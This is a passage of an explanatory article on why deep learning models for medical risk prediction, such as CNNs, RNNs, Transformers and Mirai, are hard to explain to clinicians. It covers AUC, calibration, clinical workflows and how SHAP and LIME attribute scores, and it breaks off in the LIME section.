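# Why deep learning models for medical risk prediction are hard to explain to clinicians, and what a second-opinion workflow requires

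## What a medical risk model does and what it means to explain one

A medical risk model is a formula or program that estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition now, or will develop it within a stated time. Doctors have long used short equations that combine a few facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking. More recently, researchers have built risk models with deep learning, a form of machine learning in which a neural network with many layers learns from large numbers of past cases how to turn an input into a prediction. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) analyse images, recurrent neural networks (RNNs) process a patient's records as a sequence, and the newer Transformers can do either.

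A network can take in a whole mammogram or years of hospital records, while an equation uses perhaps ten numbers. But the network computes its answer using a very large number of learned weights, and hardly any of them corresponds to something a doctor would write in the notes. The clinician receives a risk score for the patient with no indication of which features produced it, where a feature is an input that a clinician can name, such as age, a laboratory value or breast density.

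*A pipeline for developing deep learning prognostic prediction models* (Corianò, Lanera and colleagues, 2025) divides risk models into diagnostic and prognostic models. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a condition is present now, for instance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A prognostic model estimates the probability of an outcome within a set period, for instance that breast cancer will return within five years.

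### Estimating a risk and finding a disease

Software that estimates future risk is easy to confuse with software that looks for existing disease, since both may work on the same scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats them as different kinds of medical device. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, defines computer-assisted detection as covering systems that mark or highlight parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and agree or disagree.

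FDA (2025) created a separate device type for software that predicts future breast cancer when it authorized Clairity's Allix5. Allix5 uses a routine screening mammogram to estimate the percentage probability that a woman will develop breast cancer, or be diagnosed with it, within five years. Its permitted use excludes detecting or diagnosing cancer, and the radiologist is supposed to finish reading the mammogram before considering the score. A woman can therefore have a raised score when the radiologist finds nothing wrong on her mammogram, in which case an explanation of the score has no visible lump to point to.

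In practice, cancer detection and risk prediction overlap. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, give two reasons: mammograms that radiologists passed as normal sometimes contain missed or faint signs of cancer, and some benign breast diseases raise the risk of a later cancer. Part of a risk model's accuracy may therefore come from detecting small cancers that already exist.

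### Judging a risk score

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who develop the disease above those who do not. In an invented example, a model estimates the cancer risk of five women, two of whom later develop cancer. It gives those two risks of 8% and 3%, and the other three 5%, 2% and 1%. Pairing each woman who developed cancer with each who did not makes six pairs, and the woman who developed cancer has the higher score in five of them. The exception is the pair with scores of 3% and 5%. The proportion of correctly ranked pairs, here 5/6 or 0.83, is the AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The C-index extends the same idea to data in which the time until the disease appears also matters.

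The AUC to expect from a model depends on the task. Wang and colleagues ran four models on 20,187 screening examinations of 7,430 Swedish women. When the task was to identify all cancers diagnosed within two years, a commercial detection model and its companion risk model both reached an AUC of 0.92. The researchers then excluded cancers caught by screening, so the models had to identify women who had a negative screen but were diagnosed before the next round. The risk model was built for this harder task and did better on it, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the detection model and 0.64 for breast density alone.

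A model can rank patients well even if its percentages are wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model gives 1,000 women a 5% risk, about 50 should develop the disease. If 100 do, the predicted risk is half the observed risk, even if the model ranks the women perfectly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, although no woman's predicted risk would then exceed 1%.

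Calibration is a property of groups. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that nobody can observe one person's probability, only whether the disease occurred, so a clinician cannot check a single score against that patient's outcome. Averages over a whole group can also mislead. In one of their examples, a model predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack got the total number of deaths almost exactly right (a ratio of 1.01) but overestimated the risk for patients to whom it gave more than about 20%. Riley and colleagues do not reject the model for this, because treatment decisions are more likely to depend on risks of 5% to 10%, where its calibration was very good, and a patient at 40% will probably receive the same care as one at 30%.

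A decision threshold is the risk at or above which an action follows, such as a biopsy or an extra scan. Choosing one means deciding how many unnecessary procedures to accept in order to avoid missing a case. Surgeons who use ADNEX with the commonly recommended threshold of 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. At 5% the figure is nineteen, and at 40% it is three for every two. Van Calster and colleagues report that the thresholds clinicians in different countries would accept for this decision range from 5% to 40%. No statistical formula can settle these differences, because they come from how people weigh a missed cancer against unnecessary surgery.

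Capacity can also set the threshold. For their risk comparison, Wang and colleagues chose a threshold that would send about 10% of women for an MRI scan. At that threshold, the best model flagged 49.8% of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

### A model that explains itself

Logistic regression, the traditional workhorse of risk prediction, shows what a complete explanation looks like. Its formula is

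p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where p is the risk, each x is a feature, and each b is the weight that the fitting procedure attached to that feature. The first term, b₀, is the starting point for a patient whose features are all zero. The sum in the brackets is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Contributions simply add up on that scale, and the rest of the formula turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

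The patient below is invented, and so are the weights.

| Term | Log-odds added | Running total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Age | +0.3 | −3.7 | 2.4% |
| Family history | +0.7 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Dense breasts | +0.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% |

If her clinic offers an MRI scan to patients with a risk of 5% or more, she qualifies. But if the relative with breast cancer turns out to be an aunt by marriage, the clinician can remove the 0.7, which lowers the total to −3.2 and the risk to 3.9%, so she no longer qualifies. The clinician can also dispute the weight itself, for example by asking whether a grandmother who fell ill at 85 should count for the full 0.7.

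Even in this model, contributions in percentage points depend on the order of the rows, although contributions in log-odds do not. That is why dense breasts appear to add 2.9 percentage points in the table, more than family history does, even though their weight is smaller. If density came straight after the baseline, it would raise the risk from 1.8% to 2.9%, a gain of only 1.1 points.

*Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a guide to cancer prediction models for clinicians, rates the interpretability of logistic regression as high and that of CNNs as very low. But it notes that logistic regression captures an interaction, such as a family history that matters more in younger women, only if someone adds a term for it by hand. Neural networks find such interactions on their own.

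### Explanations that are part of the model and explanations added later

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, as with the invented patient. A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has made its prediction. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, make a similar distinction between models that are transparent by design and techniques that approximate what drove an opaque network's output. The most common post hoc technique is feature attribution, which assigns each feature or image region a share of the prediction, often shown as a heatmap over the scan. Researchers still dispute whether simple models have to be less accurate.

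A post hoc explanation is calculated separately from the prediction, so it can misrepresent how the model made that prediction. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) distinguish plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a clinician would expect, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. For example, some chest X-ray models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, learned to rely on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. For such a model, a heatmap centred on the drain would look wrong to a clinician but would faithfully reveal the fault, while one centred on the collapsed lung would look right and conceal it. Aktas and colleagues think plausible but unfaithful explanations are the more worrying kind, since no one can tell them from faithful ones by looking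 at them.

An evaluator can test whether a heatmap reflects the model's computation, for instance by blanking out the region it highlights and measuring whether the prediction changes as it should. This is a better test than judging the heatmap by eye. Logistic regression doesn't need such a test, because the list of terms that explains a prediction is also the computation that produced it.

### What a clinician may want to know

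"Explain this score" can be a request for several different things, and an answer to one may be useless for another.

A clinician may want to know which facts drove the score. The column of log-odds shows this for the invented patient, but for a deep network the answer has to come from an attribution method, which may not accurately reflect how the network computed the score.

The clinician may instead doubt that the model is reliable for patients like this one. Even an accurate explanation of the score would not resolve that doubt, because the model may have applied the same reasoning to people for whom it does not hold. The relevant evidence comes from validation studies, which measure how well the model ranked patients by risk (discrimination) and how closely its predicted risks matched observed rates (calibration) among patients of the same age and background, scanned on the same make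 of machine. Mammography models trained on one manufacturer's images, for example, have done worse on images from other manufacturers' equipment. FDA requires makers of breast cancer risk software to test discrimination and calibration by study site, demographic subgroup and imaging system, and to describe in the labelling any groups for whom the device may not perform as expected. Uncertainty quantification methods add information about the individual case. One method compares the predictions of several separately trained networks and treats wide disagreement as a warning. The risk score does not show how reliable the prediction is, since a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

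Finally, a clinician may ask what would change the score. A counterfactual explanation shows the most similar case that the model would rate differently, perhaps the same mammogram with a smaller or smoother lesion. It describes the model's behavior and is not advice about the patient. The hypothetical woman would score 4.7% instead of 7.6% without dense breasts, but a drug that reduced her breast density would not necessarily lower her risk by that amount. In their guide for oncology clinicians, Wang and colleagues also stress the difference between predicting what will happen and establishing why.

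### Where the model sits in the clinic

The same software can be used for triage, as a concurrent aid, for autonomous decisions or as a second opinion. These four roles differ in when a clinician sees the output and who makes the decision.

In triage, the model sorts cases before anyone reads them. Sometimes it only raises an alert. The FDA cleared such a product for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis in November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). In breast screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram, triage usually means deciding how many of them read it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations. Triage cut the number of initial readings by 44% to 70% and left the cancer detection rate roughly unchanged.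 But only two of the 13 studies were prospective service evaluations or randomised trials, and most of the others simulated the new workflow on past examinations.

When the model is used as a concurrent aid, the clinician can see its output throughout the reading and still makes the decision. Two studies in the same review tested this arrangement and found weak evidence that it helps detect more cancers, but they had too little data to be sure.

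An autonomous model decides without a clinician. Blake (2026) reported in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal screening mammograms with no direct review by a radiologist. Some triage schemes are also partly autonomous, because they close the lowest-scoring examinations without a human reading.

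A second opinion is a separate assessment of the case, which the clinician compares with their own before deciding. The order of the two assessments matters. For devices that act as a second reader, FDA describes a test in which the clinician completes an ordinary reading before seeing the output. In the GEMINI study at a British screening centre, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiology readers assessed each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the software's output. If they decided against recalling a woman but the software had flagged her for recall, the case went to arbitration, where two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious regions marked.

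That arrangement suits a detection tool because the panel can inspect the marked region and decide. A five-year risk score is harder to arbitrate because the radiologist's report on a normal mammogram may contain no estimate of future risk to compare it with, and the panel may have no region to inspect.

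## How CNNs, RNNs and Transformers turn patient data into a risk score

In logistic regression every feature keeps its own weight until the last step, so a clinician can find the 0.7 for family history and remove it. A single unit in a neural network works in roughly the same way. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple curve. But the network feeds the outputs of hundreds of these units into a second layer, and that layer's outputs into a third. From the second layer on, the units add up the outputs of other units instead of facts about the patient.

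A training program calculates predictions for patients with known outcomes, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each unit ends up with whatever weights reduced the error, and nobody decides what it should stand for. Only some units come to respond to things a doctor would recognise.

### A mammogram in a CNN

A computer stores a mammogram as a grid of brightness values. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what the CNN inside one such model had learned, using images of 1,664 by 2,048 pixels. That is about 3.4 million numbers per view, and a screening examination normally has four views. None of these numbers is a feature that a clinician could name. A pixel with a brightness of 180 may belong to a tumour, a blood vessel or a fold of skin,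 and it would have shown something else if the woman had stood a few millimetres to the left. Anything resembling a nameable feature therefore has to form as the CNN processes the image.

A CNN processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. It moves a three-by-three filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies each of the nine pixels by the matching weight and adds the results. Suppose each row of the filter is −1, 0 and 1. Over evenly bright tissue, the products cancel and the sum is 0. At the left border of a bright spot, where each row of pixels is 10, 10 and 50, each row contributes 40 and the sum is 120. The output is a new grid with high values wherever the image turns from dark to bright, going left to right. Each layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and training sets all their weights.

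The next layer applies its own filters to these grids, so it can respond to combinations of patterns, such as several thin lines that meet at a point. A radiologist might call that spiculation, the star-like outline of many cancers. Between some layers, pooling shrinks the grids, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This makes the network less sensitive to a pattern's exact position, but it also discards that position. After many layers, a single value depends on a large part of the breast. A final pooling step reduces each grid to its average or maximum.

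The standard ResNet-18, a widely used CNN with 18 layers of weights, produces 512 such numbers, and its final layer computes the result as a weighted sum of them. This last step is as simple as logistic regression, and anyone with the model can print out its weights. But a table of these weights would label its rows only "number 1" to "number 512", which gives a clinician no way to dispute any of them.

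*Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* (Jones, Islam et al., 2022) describes radiomics, an older method of image analysis in which software measures a tumour in ways that people defined beforehand, such as its diameter and its entropy, which is how random the brightness values are. A statistical method then picks a small set of these measurements for the prediction. Entropy isn't an everyday word in a clinic, but a doctor can look it up. Radiomics often needs a person to help outline the tumour, which is tedious and error-prone. Deep learning became popular partly because it needs neither the outline nor a predefined list of measurements, but without that list, the measurements it uses have no names that a doctor can look up.

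### A series of blood tests in an RNN

Health records are different, because their entries have names from the start. A haemoglobin of 9.8 on 3 March is something a clinician can check and dispute. An RNN takes in such values one visit at a time and carries a running summary forward:

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t−1))

Here x_t is the list of results from visit t, h_(t−1) is the summary after the previous visit, and W and U are tables of learned weights. The function f is usually the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The summary h, called the hidden state, is in practice a list of dozens or hundreds of numbers. After the last visit, a final layer turns it into a risk score.

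The smallest case has one input and one number in the hidden state. In this invented example, the input is 1 if haemoglobin is low and 0 if it is normal, W is 0.8, U is 0.5, and the state starts at 0.

| Visit | Haemoglobin | Calculation | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | tanh(0.8 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) | 0 |
| 2 | low | tanh(0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) | 0.66 |
| 3 | low | tanh(0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.66) | 0.81 |

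The low result at visit 2 raised the state by 0.66. If the third result had been normal, the state would have ended at 0.32, so the low result at visit 3 raised it by only 0.49. The effect of a laboratory value therefore depends on what came before it, whereas in logistic regression family history added 0.7 log-odds for every woman who had one. The order of events is also hard to infer from the final state. Three low results in a row would have produced 0.84, almost the same as the 0.81 in the table.

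A longer hidden state can distinguish more of these histories, but W and U mix all the inputs and old entries into each new entry, so after ten visits no entry represents only haemoglobin or only the March visit. Many medical RNNs use a variant called the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has extra learned weights that control how much of the old summary to keep. *A Digital Twin Framework for Per-Fraction Prediction of Normal Tissue Toxicity* describes a GRU that updates the estimated risk of tissue damage at each radiotherapy session for lung cancer, using that session's scans and radiation dose. The paper presents it as a demonstration of feasibility, not as a clinically validated model.

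Developers accept the mixing because a patient's history affects their risk. In *ATLAS*, Nissen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an illness in which the chance of getting worse grows with the time a patient has already been sick. Two patients in the same state today have different risks if one has been sick longer, and a model that receives only today's state cannot tell them apart.

### Coded diagnoses in a Transformer

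In an RNN, an early event can affect the result only if the summary retains information about it through every later update. A Transformer can combine information from any two events directly. Its input might be a list of dated diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. For each code, the network looks up a list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and adds information about the date or the patient's age. This first step already replaces the diagnosis code with numbers, though each event still has its own list.

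The operation that mixes the lists is attention:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

From each event's list of numbers, the network computes three more lists, called the query, key and value. The tables Q, K and V hold these lists for all events. To find out how strongly event A should draw on event B, the network multiplies each entry of A's query by the matching entry of B's key and adds the products. It then divides this score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key lists, to keep the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns A's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Event A then receives the weighted average of all the value lists.

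Suppose a patient's record has three entries: tobacco dependence in 2009, chronic bronchitis in 2016 and coughing up blood in 2024. The query for coughing up blood scores 4 against the key for tobacco and 2 against each of the other two keys, including its own. With d = 4, dividing by √d gives 2, 1 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. So 58% of the mixture that the network adds to "coughing up blood" comes from tobacco, which is useful because the symptom is more alarming in a smoker.

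In the next layer, however, any event that draws on "coughing up blood" also receives the tobacco information now stored there. Each layer runs several of these attention operations in parallel, then passes every list through a small network. After a few layers, every position contains information from the others, so a large weight on a position no longer means a large weight on the event that started there. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights can serve as explanations.

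### Transformers for whole health records

Delphi-2M, a model from 2025, applies this design to a person's medical history. It works like the language models behind chatbots, but with diagnoses in place of words. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the model uses a person's history to predict the probability of the next health event and the time until it happens. Its developers trained it on records from UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers.

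Nissen and colleagues explain how to get a five-year risk from a model that only predicts the next event. The computer draws a next event at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the record, and repeats this until the patient dies or the period ends. Running the simulation 10,000 times gives 10,000 possible futures for the same patient. If 700 of them contain lung cancer within five years, and no simulated patient drops out early, the risk is 7%. Simulating more futures makes the percentage steadier but cannot correct an error in what the network learned.

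In their simulations, where the true survival curves were known exactly, small RNNs and Transformers used in this way did better than all eight conventional survival models once patients had some history. The best one's average error was 62% to 84% lower than that of the strongest conventional model. Three of the conventional models also received the history, so access to it does not fully explain the gap. A drawback for clinicians is that the 7% comes from a count over ten thousand chains of calculation, and a diagnosis from 2009 may have affected some of them and not others.

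Larger systems combine several kinds of data. Oncoformer, a Transformer published in July 2026, uses health records and chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on a Chinese cohort of 3.67 million people with 17.7 million visits and tested it on outside groups, including UK Biobank. It estimates whether a person has cancer now, predicts cancers up to a year before diagnosis with an AUC of 0.87, and estimates tumour stage and response to treatment.

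Some of the numbers that go into such a model can be estimates. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a Transformer that takes in 39 routine blood tests and predicts which of 162 diagnoses will follow within two years. The published version, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, reports that the Transformer beat models that ignored the sequence of results by 0.024 to 0.070 in average AUC. Patients rarely have every test on every date, so a separate model estimates the missing results. The researchers removed patients who had a quarter or less of the possible values, so for some of those who remained, well over half of the input may be estimates. A doctor who asks which blood result raised the score could get an answer about a test that the patient never had.

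### Mirai, from four X-ray views to five yearly risks

*Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021) presents Mirai, a model that joins a CNN to a Transformer. Mirai takes the four standard views of a mammogram, two of each breast, and returns the probability of breast cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. The researchers trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

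The image encoder, a ResNet-18, turns each view separately into a list of numbers, using the same weights each time. The aggregator, a Transformer, combines the four lists, each labeled with its breast and angle, into one list for the whole examination. In this step, a pattern in the left breast can affect how much a pattern in the right breast counts. A score that depends on such a comparison can't be explained by pointing to a single region in one image.

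The risk factor predictor then estimates from the mammogram the facts that a traditional formula, the Tyrer-Cuzick model, uses, such as age, weight, family history and hormonal factors. If the clinic supplies the real values, Mirai uses those in the final step. If not, it uses its own estimates. Yala and colleagues designed it this way so that hospitals that don't collect the information could still run the model. The "family history" in the calculation may therefore be an estimate from an X-ray image. Even if a doctor corrects a value the clinic supplied, the correction changes only part of the last layer's input, because that layer also receives the list from the aggregator.

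The additive-hazard layer produces the five risks. MIT News' *Robust artificial intelligence tools to predict future cancer* explains its principle, which is that the network calculates each year's risk as an extension of the risk for the year before. In the released code the formula is

risk within k years = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + h₁ + … + h_k))

where b is a starting value and each h is the addition for one year, which can never be negative. The five-year risk therefore cannot be lower than the two-year risk, an absurdity that separate models for each period could produce. The design also lets the model learn from women whom the hospital followed for only two or three years. With invented numbers for one woman, the calculation looks like this:

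| Term | Added | Running total | Risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.6 | −4.6 | |
| Year 1 | +0.3 | −4.3 | 1.3% |
| Year 2 | +0.4 | −3.9 | 2.0% |
| Year 3 | +0.3 | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| Year 4 | +0.2 | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| Year 5 | +0.4 | −3.0 | 4.7% |

The table has the same form as the one for logistic regression, and its terms add up to the score, but its rows are years. The clinician learns nothing about the woman from knowing that year 2 contributed 0.4, because the network computed that 0.4 from the whole list of numbers for the examination, together with the risk factors.

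Yala and colleagues also had to stop Mirai's risk assessments from unintentionally reflecting which mammography machine had taken the images. A separate program, trained to identify the machine from the risk assessments alone, did so with an AUC of 0.76 for an early version of Mirai. A radiologist looking at a score of 4.7% could not have noticed this problem. The team retrained Mirai alongside a second network that tried to identify the machine, and penalised Mirai whenever that network succeeded. The AUC then fell to 0.50, which is chance. This correction covers only the two types of machine in the training data, both made by Hologic.

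### Where the opacity comes from

The most obvious reason these models are hard to explain is their size. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and reuses most of them at every position in the image, so a single mammogram view takes more than 100 billion multiplications. ConcertAI's *Developing a pan-cancer foundation model for digital patient representation and clinical prediction* describes a Transformer for cancer records with over 1.3 billion weights. No one can follow such a calculation by hand. But size can't be the only cause, because a logistic regression with ten thousand terms would be tedious to read, yet each term would have a name, and a clinician could sort the terms and look at the largest.

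A network has no such list, because it spreads each piece of information over many units and uses each unit for many purposes. Evidence for this comes from attempts to undo the mixing. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a compact Transformer inspired by Delphi-2M on 5.1 million first diagnoses from UK Biobank. The model represents each event as a list of 256 numbers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few components chosen from a much larger set, here 4,096 for each of the model's two layers. The rebuilt lists preserved the model's top prediction in over 98% of the places they checked. They catalogued 7,712 components, including ones for diagnoses, combinations of diseases, age groups and quirks of how hospitals record data. The model was small, and each person had only about ten diagnoses on average. Some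 cancer models mix information on purpose. *Multi–Cancer Risk Prediction Using Transformers Trained on Large-Scale Longitudinal EHR Data* reports a model that learns some internal patterns shared by several types of cancer, so a unit may bear on more than one disease.

Interactions would make a deep network hard to explain even if every unit had a clear meaning. Suppose a family history adds 0.3 to the log-odds for a 65-year-old woman and 1.1 for a 40-year-old woman. The extra 0.8 comes from family history and youth together, and nothing in the calculation assigns it to one or the other. A deep network can contain a vast number of such interactions, many involving more than two inputs, and none has its own coefficient, as an interaction term in a logistic regression does. To say how much family history contributed, someone has to choose a rule for dividing up the shared part, and different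 rules give different answers.

Correlated inputs create another ambiguity, even in simple models. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect the amount of red cells in the blood and nearly always rise and fall together. One model may put all the weight on haemoglobin, while another splits it equally between the two. Both models would assign almost every patient the same risk, but an accurate explanation would attribute that risk to haemoglobin alone in the first model and to both tests in the second. A mammogram has millions of pixels, and neighbouring ones are correlated in the same way. Correlation also means that deleting a feature may not remove its influence. According to MIT News, a network can easily predict a woman's age and menopausal status from her mammogram, so age would still affect Mirai's score if it were deleted from the list of risk factors.

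The hardest cause to remedy is that a network may respond to something medicine has no word for. Constance Lehman, a radiologist and one of Mirai's developers, told *Wired* that AI tools are "extracting information that my eye and my brain can't". If Lehman is right, no explanation can put all of that information into terms radiologists use. But an unnamed signal can also be a flaw, as the mammography machines showed, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether the network has found real information or a flaw. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?* describes Mirai as "largely a black box" and adds that it is unclear why the model seems to perform well.

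Researchers can give a model component a convincing but wrong label. Antal and colleagues discuss a component that responds to acid reflux and often occurs in people with gastritis. It might represent the two diseases together, but many people with reflux also have gastritis, so a component that responded only to reflux would show the same pattern. Antal and colleagues therefore compare the gastritis rate for each component with the rate expected from the diagnoses it responds to, and count only an excess as evidence that the component captures more than those diagnoses.

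### What publishing the code and weights changes

Yala and colleagues released Mirai's code and the trained model. Delphi-2M's developers shared their code and a synthetic dataset for training a version of the model. *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes a version that runs in an ordinary web browser, so a person's records never leave the computer. This openness lets outsiders repeat a calculation, test a model on their own patients and look for faults, which is much harder with a commercial product that returns only a number. But it doesn't remove any of the causes of opacity. Mirai's weights already specify exactly how it reaches a score of 4.7%, but a way to express that calculation in terms of the patient is still missing.

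The study by Jia and colleagues illustrates the work this takes. They cut 72,268 mammograms from NYU Langone Health in New York into squares of 224 by 224 pixels, ran the squares through Mirai's trained image encoder and grouped those for which it produced similar numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted five-year cancer risk from each group's share of the breast. Finally, they looked at sample squares from the groups that raised the predicted risk most and described what they saw, which included dense tissue and scattered specks of calcium, but also the metal clips that doctors leave after a biopsy.

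People named the patterns in this account by looking at images, not by examining the model's weights. The regression also bypassed Mirai's aggregator and hazard layer, so it shows what the encoder can distinguish and how that relates to cancer, but not how much the complete model relies on each pattern.

Sparse autoencoders get closer to the model's own calculation. For a separate task, identifying people whose prescriptions suggested treatment-resistant depression, Antal and colleagues rewrote a classifier's score exactly as a weighted sum of components. This gives the score the same form as logistic regression, but somebody has to establish from evidence what each component means, and the components can change each time the autoencoder is trained. When the researchers trained it three times on the same Transformer, only 53% of the components with enough data to compare appeared in at least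 two runs.

Researchers have begun to apply the same technique to mammograms. *Mammo-FM* (2025) splits the internal numbers of a breast imaging model into 16,384 components and ranks them by their effect on the predicted risk. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) searches for components that respond to masses or suspicious calcifications, then changes groups of them and records how the output changes. The second step matters because a component can respond reliably to calcifications without influencing the prediction.

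## How explanation methods divide a risk score among features

Sparse autoencoders need access to a network's internal numbers, and someone then has to work out what thousands of components mean. Most medical researchers take the simpler route of leaving the network as it is and applying a feature attribution method. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies published between 2020 and 2025. SHAP appeared in 21 of them, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Imaging studies mostly used Grad-CAM heatmaps, while studies of patient records and measurements mostly used SHAP and LIME.

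### SHAP

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's score and a base value, the average score when no feature is known. The method needs the model, the patient's data and a group of other patients for comparison. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how the calculation starts from the base value, adds the patient's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Because the order affects the result, SHAP averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

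In an invented model with two features, A and B, the expected risk is 2% when neither feature is known, 4% when only A is known, 5% when only B is known and 13% when both are known.

| Order | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 4 − 2 = 2 | 13 − 4 = 9 |
| B first | 13 − 5 = 8 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Average | 5 | 6 |

The output is a list or bar chart in which A has 5 points and B has 6, which add up to the 11-point rise from 2% to 13%. For any number of features M, the formula for the share of feature i is

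φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The sum runs over every such set. The last bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins the set, and the fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly that set comes before i. With two features, both fractions are 1/2.

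The bar chart does not show how much of the risk comes from the interaction between A and B. On its own, A adds 2 points and B adds 3, so the remaining 6 points come from having both. SHAP splits those 6 equally, 3 to each feature. A second model with risks of 2%, 7%, 8% and 13% has no interaction but would produce the same chart. Suppose the clinician decides that the information about B is unreliable and subtracts the 6 points the chart assigns to B. The result is 7%, which is correct for the second model, but the first model's risk with only A known is 4%. If the clinic acts at 5%, this error changes the decision.

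Some of the interaction comes from the percentage scale. If the separate effects of A and B added up on the log-odds scale, as they do in logistic regression, the combined risk would be 9.7%, not 7%. The interaction is therefore smaller in log-odds, but a SHAP chart on that scale would still divide it between A and B without showing it.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it takes v(S) as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, stresses that someone has to choose v(S) and that the choice affects the shares.

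Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software has to fill in the "unknown" features. Lundberg and Lee define the expected score as an average over cases that match the patient on the known features. To simplify the calculation, they allow an approximation that treats the features as independent, so the software can fill the gaps with values from any patient. When features are correlated, this produces impossible patients, such as one with a haemoglobin of 8 g/dL and the haematocrit of a healthy person. The network was not trained on such patients, so its output for them may mean very little, but that output is still included in the average.

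The two ways of filling in values can give different answers even for a very simple model. Suppose a model uses only haemoglobin and gives a risk of 10% if it is low and 2% if it is normal. Half of the comparison patients have low haemoglobin, so the base value is 6%, and those same patients have low haematocrit. A patient with both results low is 4 percentage points above the base value. If the software fills in values from any patient, haemoglobin gets all 4 points. If it uses only matching patients, knowing that either result is low raises the expected risk to 10%, so each test gets 2 points. Both splits are correct, 4–0 as a description of the model's formula and 2–2 as a description of the information each test carries. A clinician who sees only the chart will not know which one it shows.

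The comparison group also sets the base value. In logistic regression, if features are independent, a feature's SHAP value on the log-odds scale is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the group average. The invented patient in the first section had a family history, which the model gives a weight of 0.7. If 20% of the comparison group have a family history, her SHAP value for that feature is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and a woman without one gets −0.14. If the group comes from a clinic for families with breast cancer, where everyone has a family history, the patient's value is zero. All three figures are correct, but they depend on the comparison group, which the chart may not name.

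A feature can receive a share of the risk score without causing the disease, and the most tempting mistake is to read the shares as causes. Suppose a cancer model gives 3 points to a recent referral to a breast clinic. A doctor made the referral because of a lump, so cancelling it would lower the score without changing the woman's risk.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for patients similar to the one in question. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) create thousands of altered copies of the case to be explained, with some of its features removed. For images, they divide the picture into patches of similar pixels and grey out some of the patches. The model scores every copy. LIME then fits a linear formula to these scores, giving more weight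 to copies closer to the original, and limits the formula to a small number of features. It outputs those features and their coefficients.

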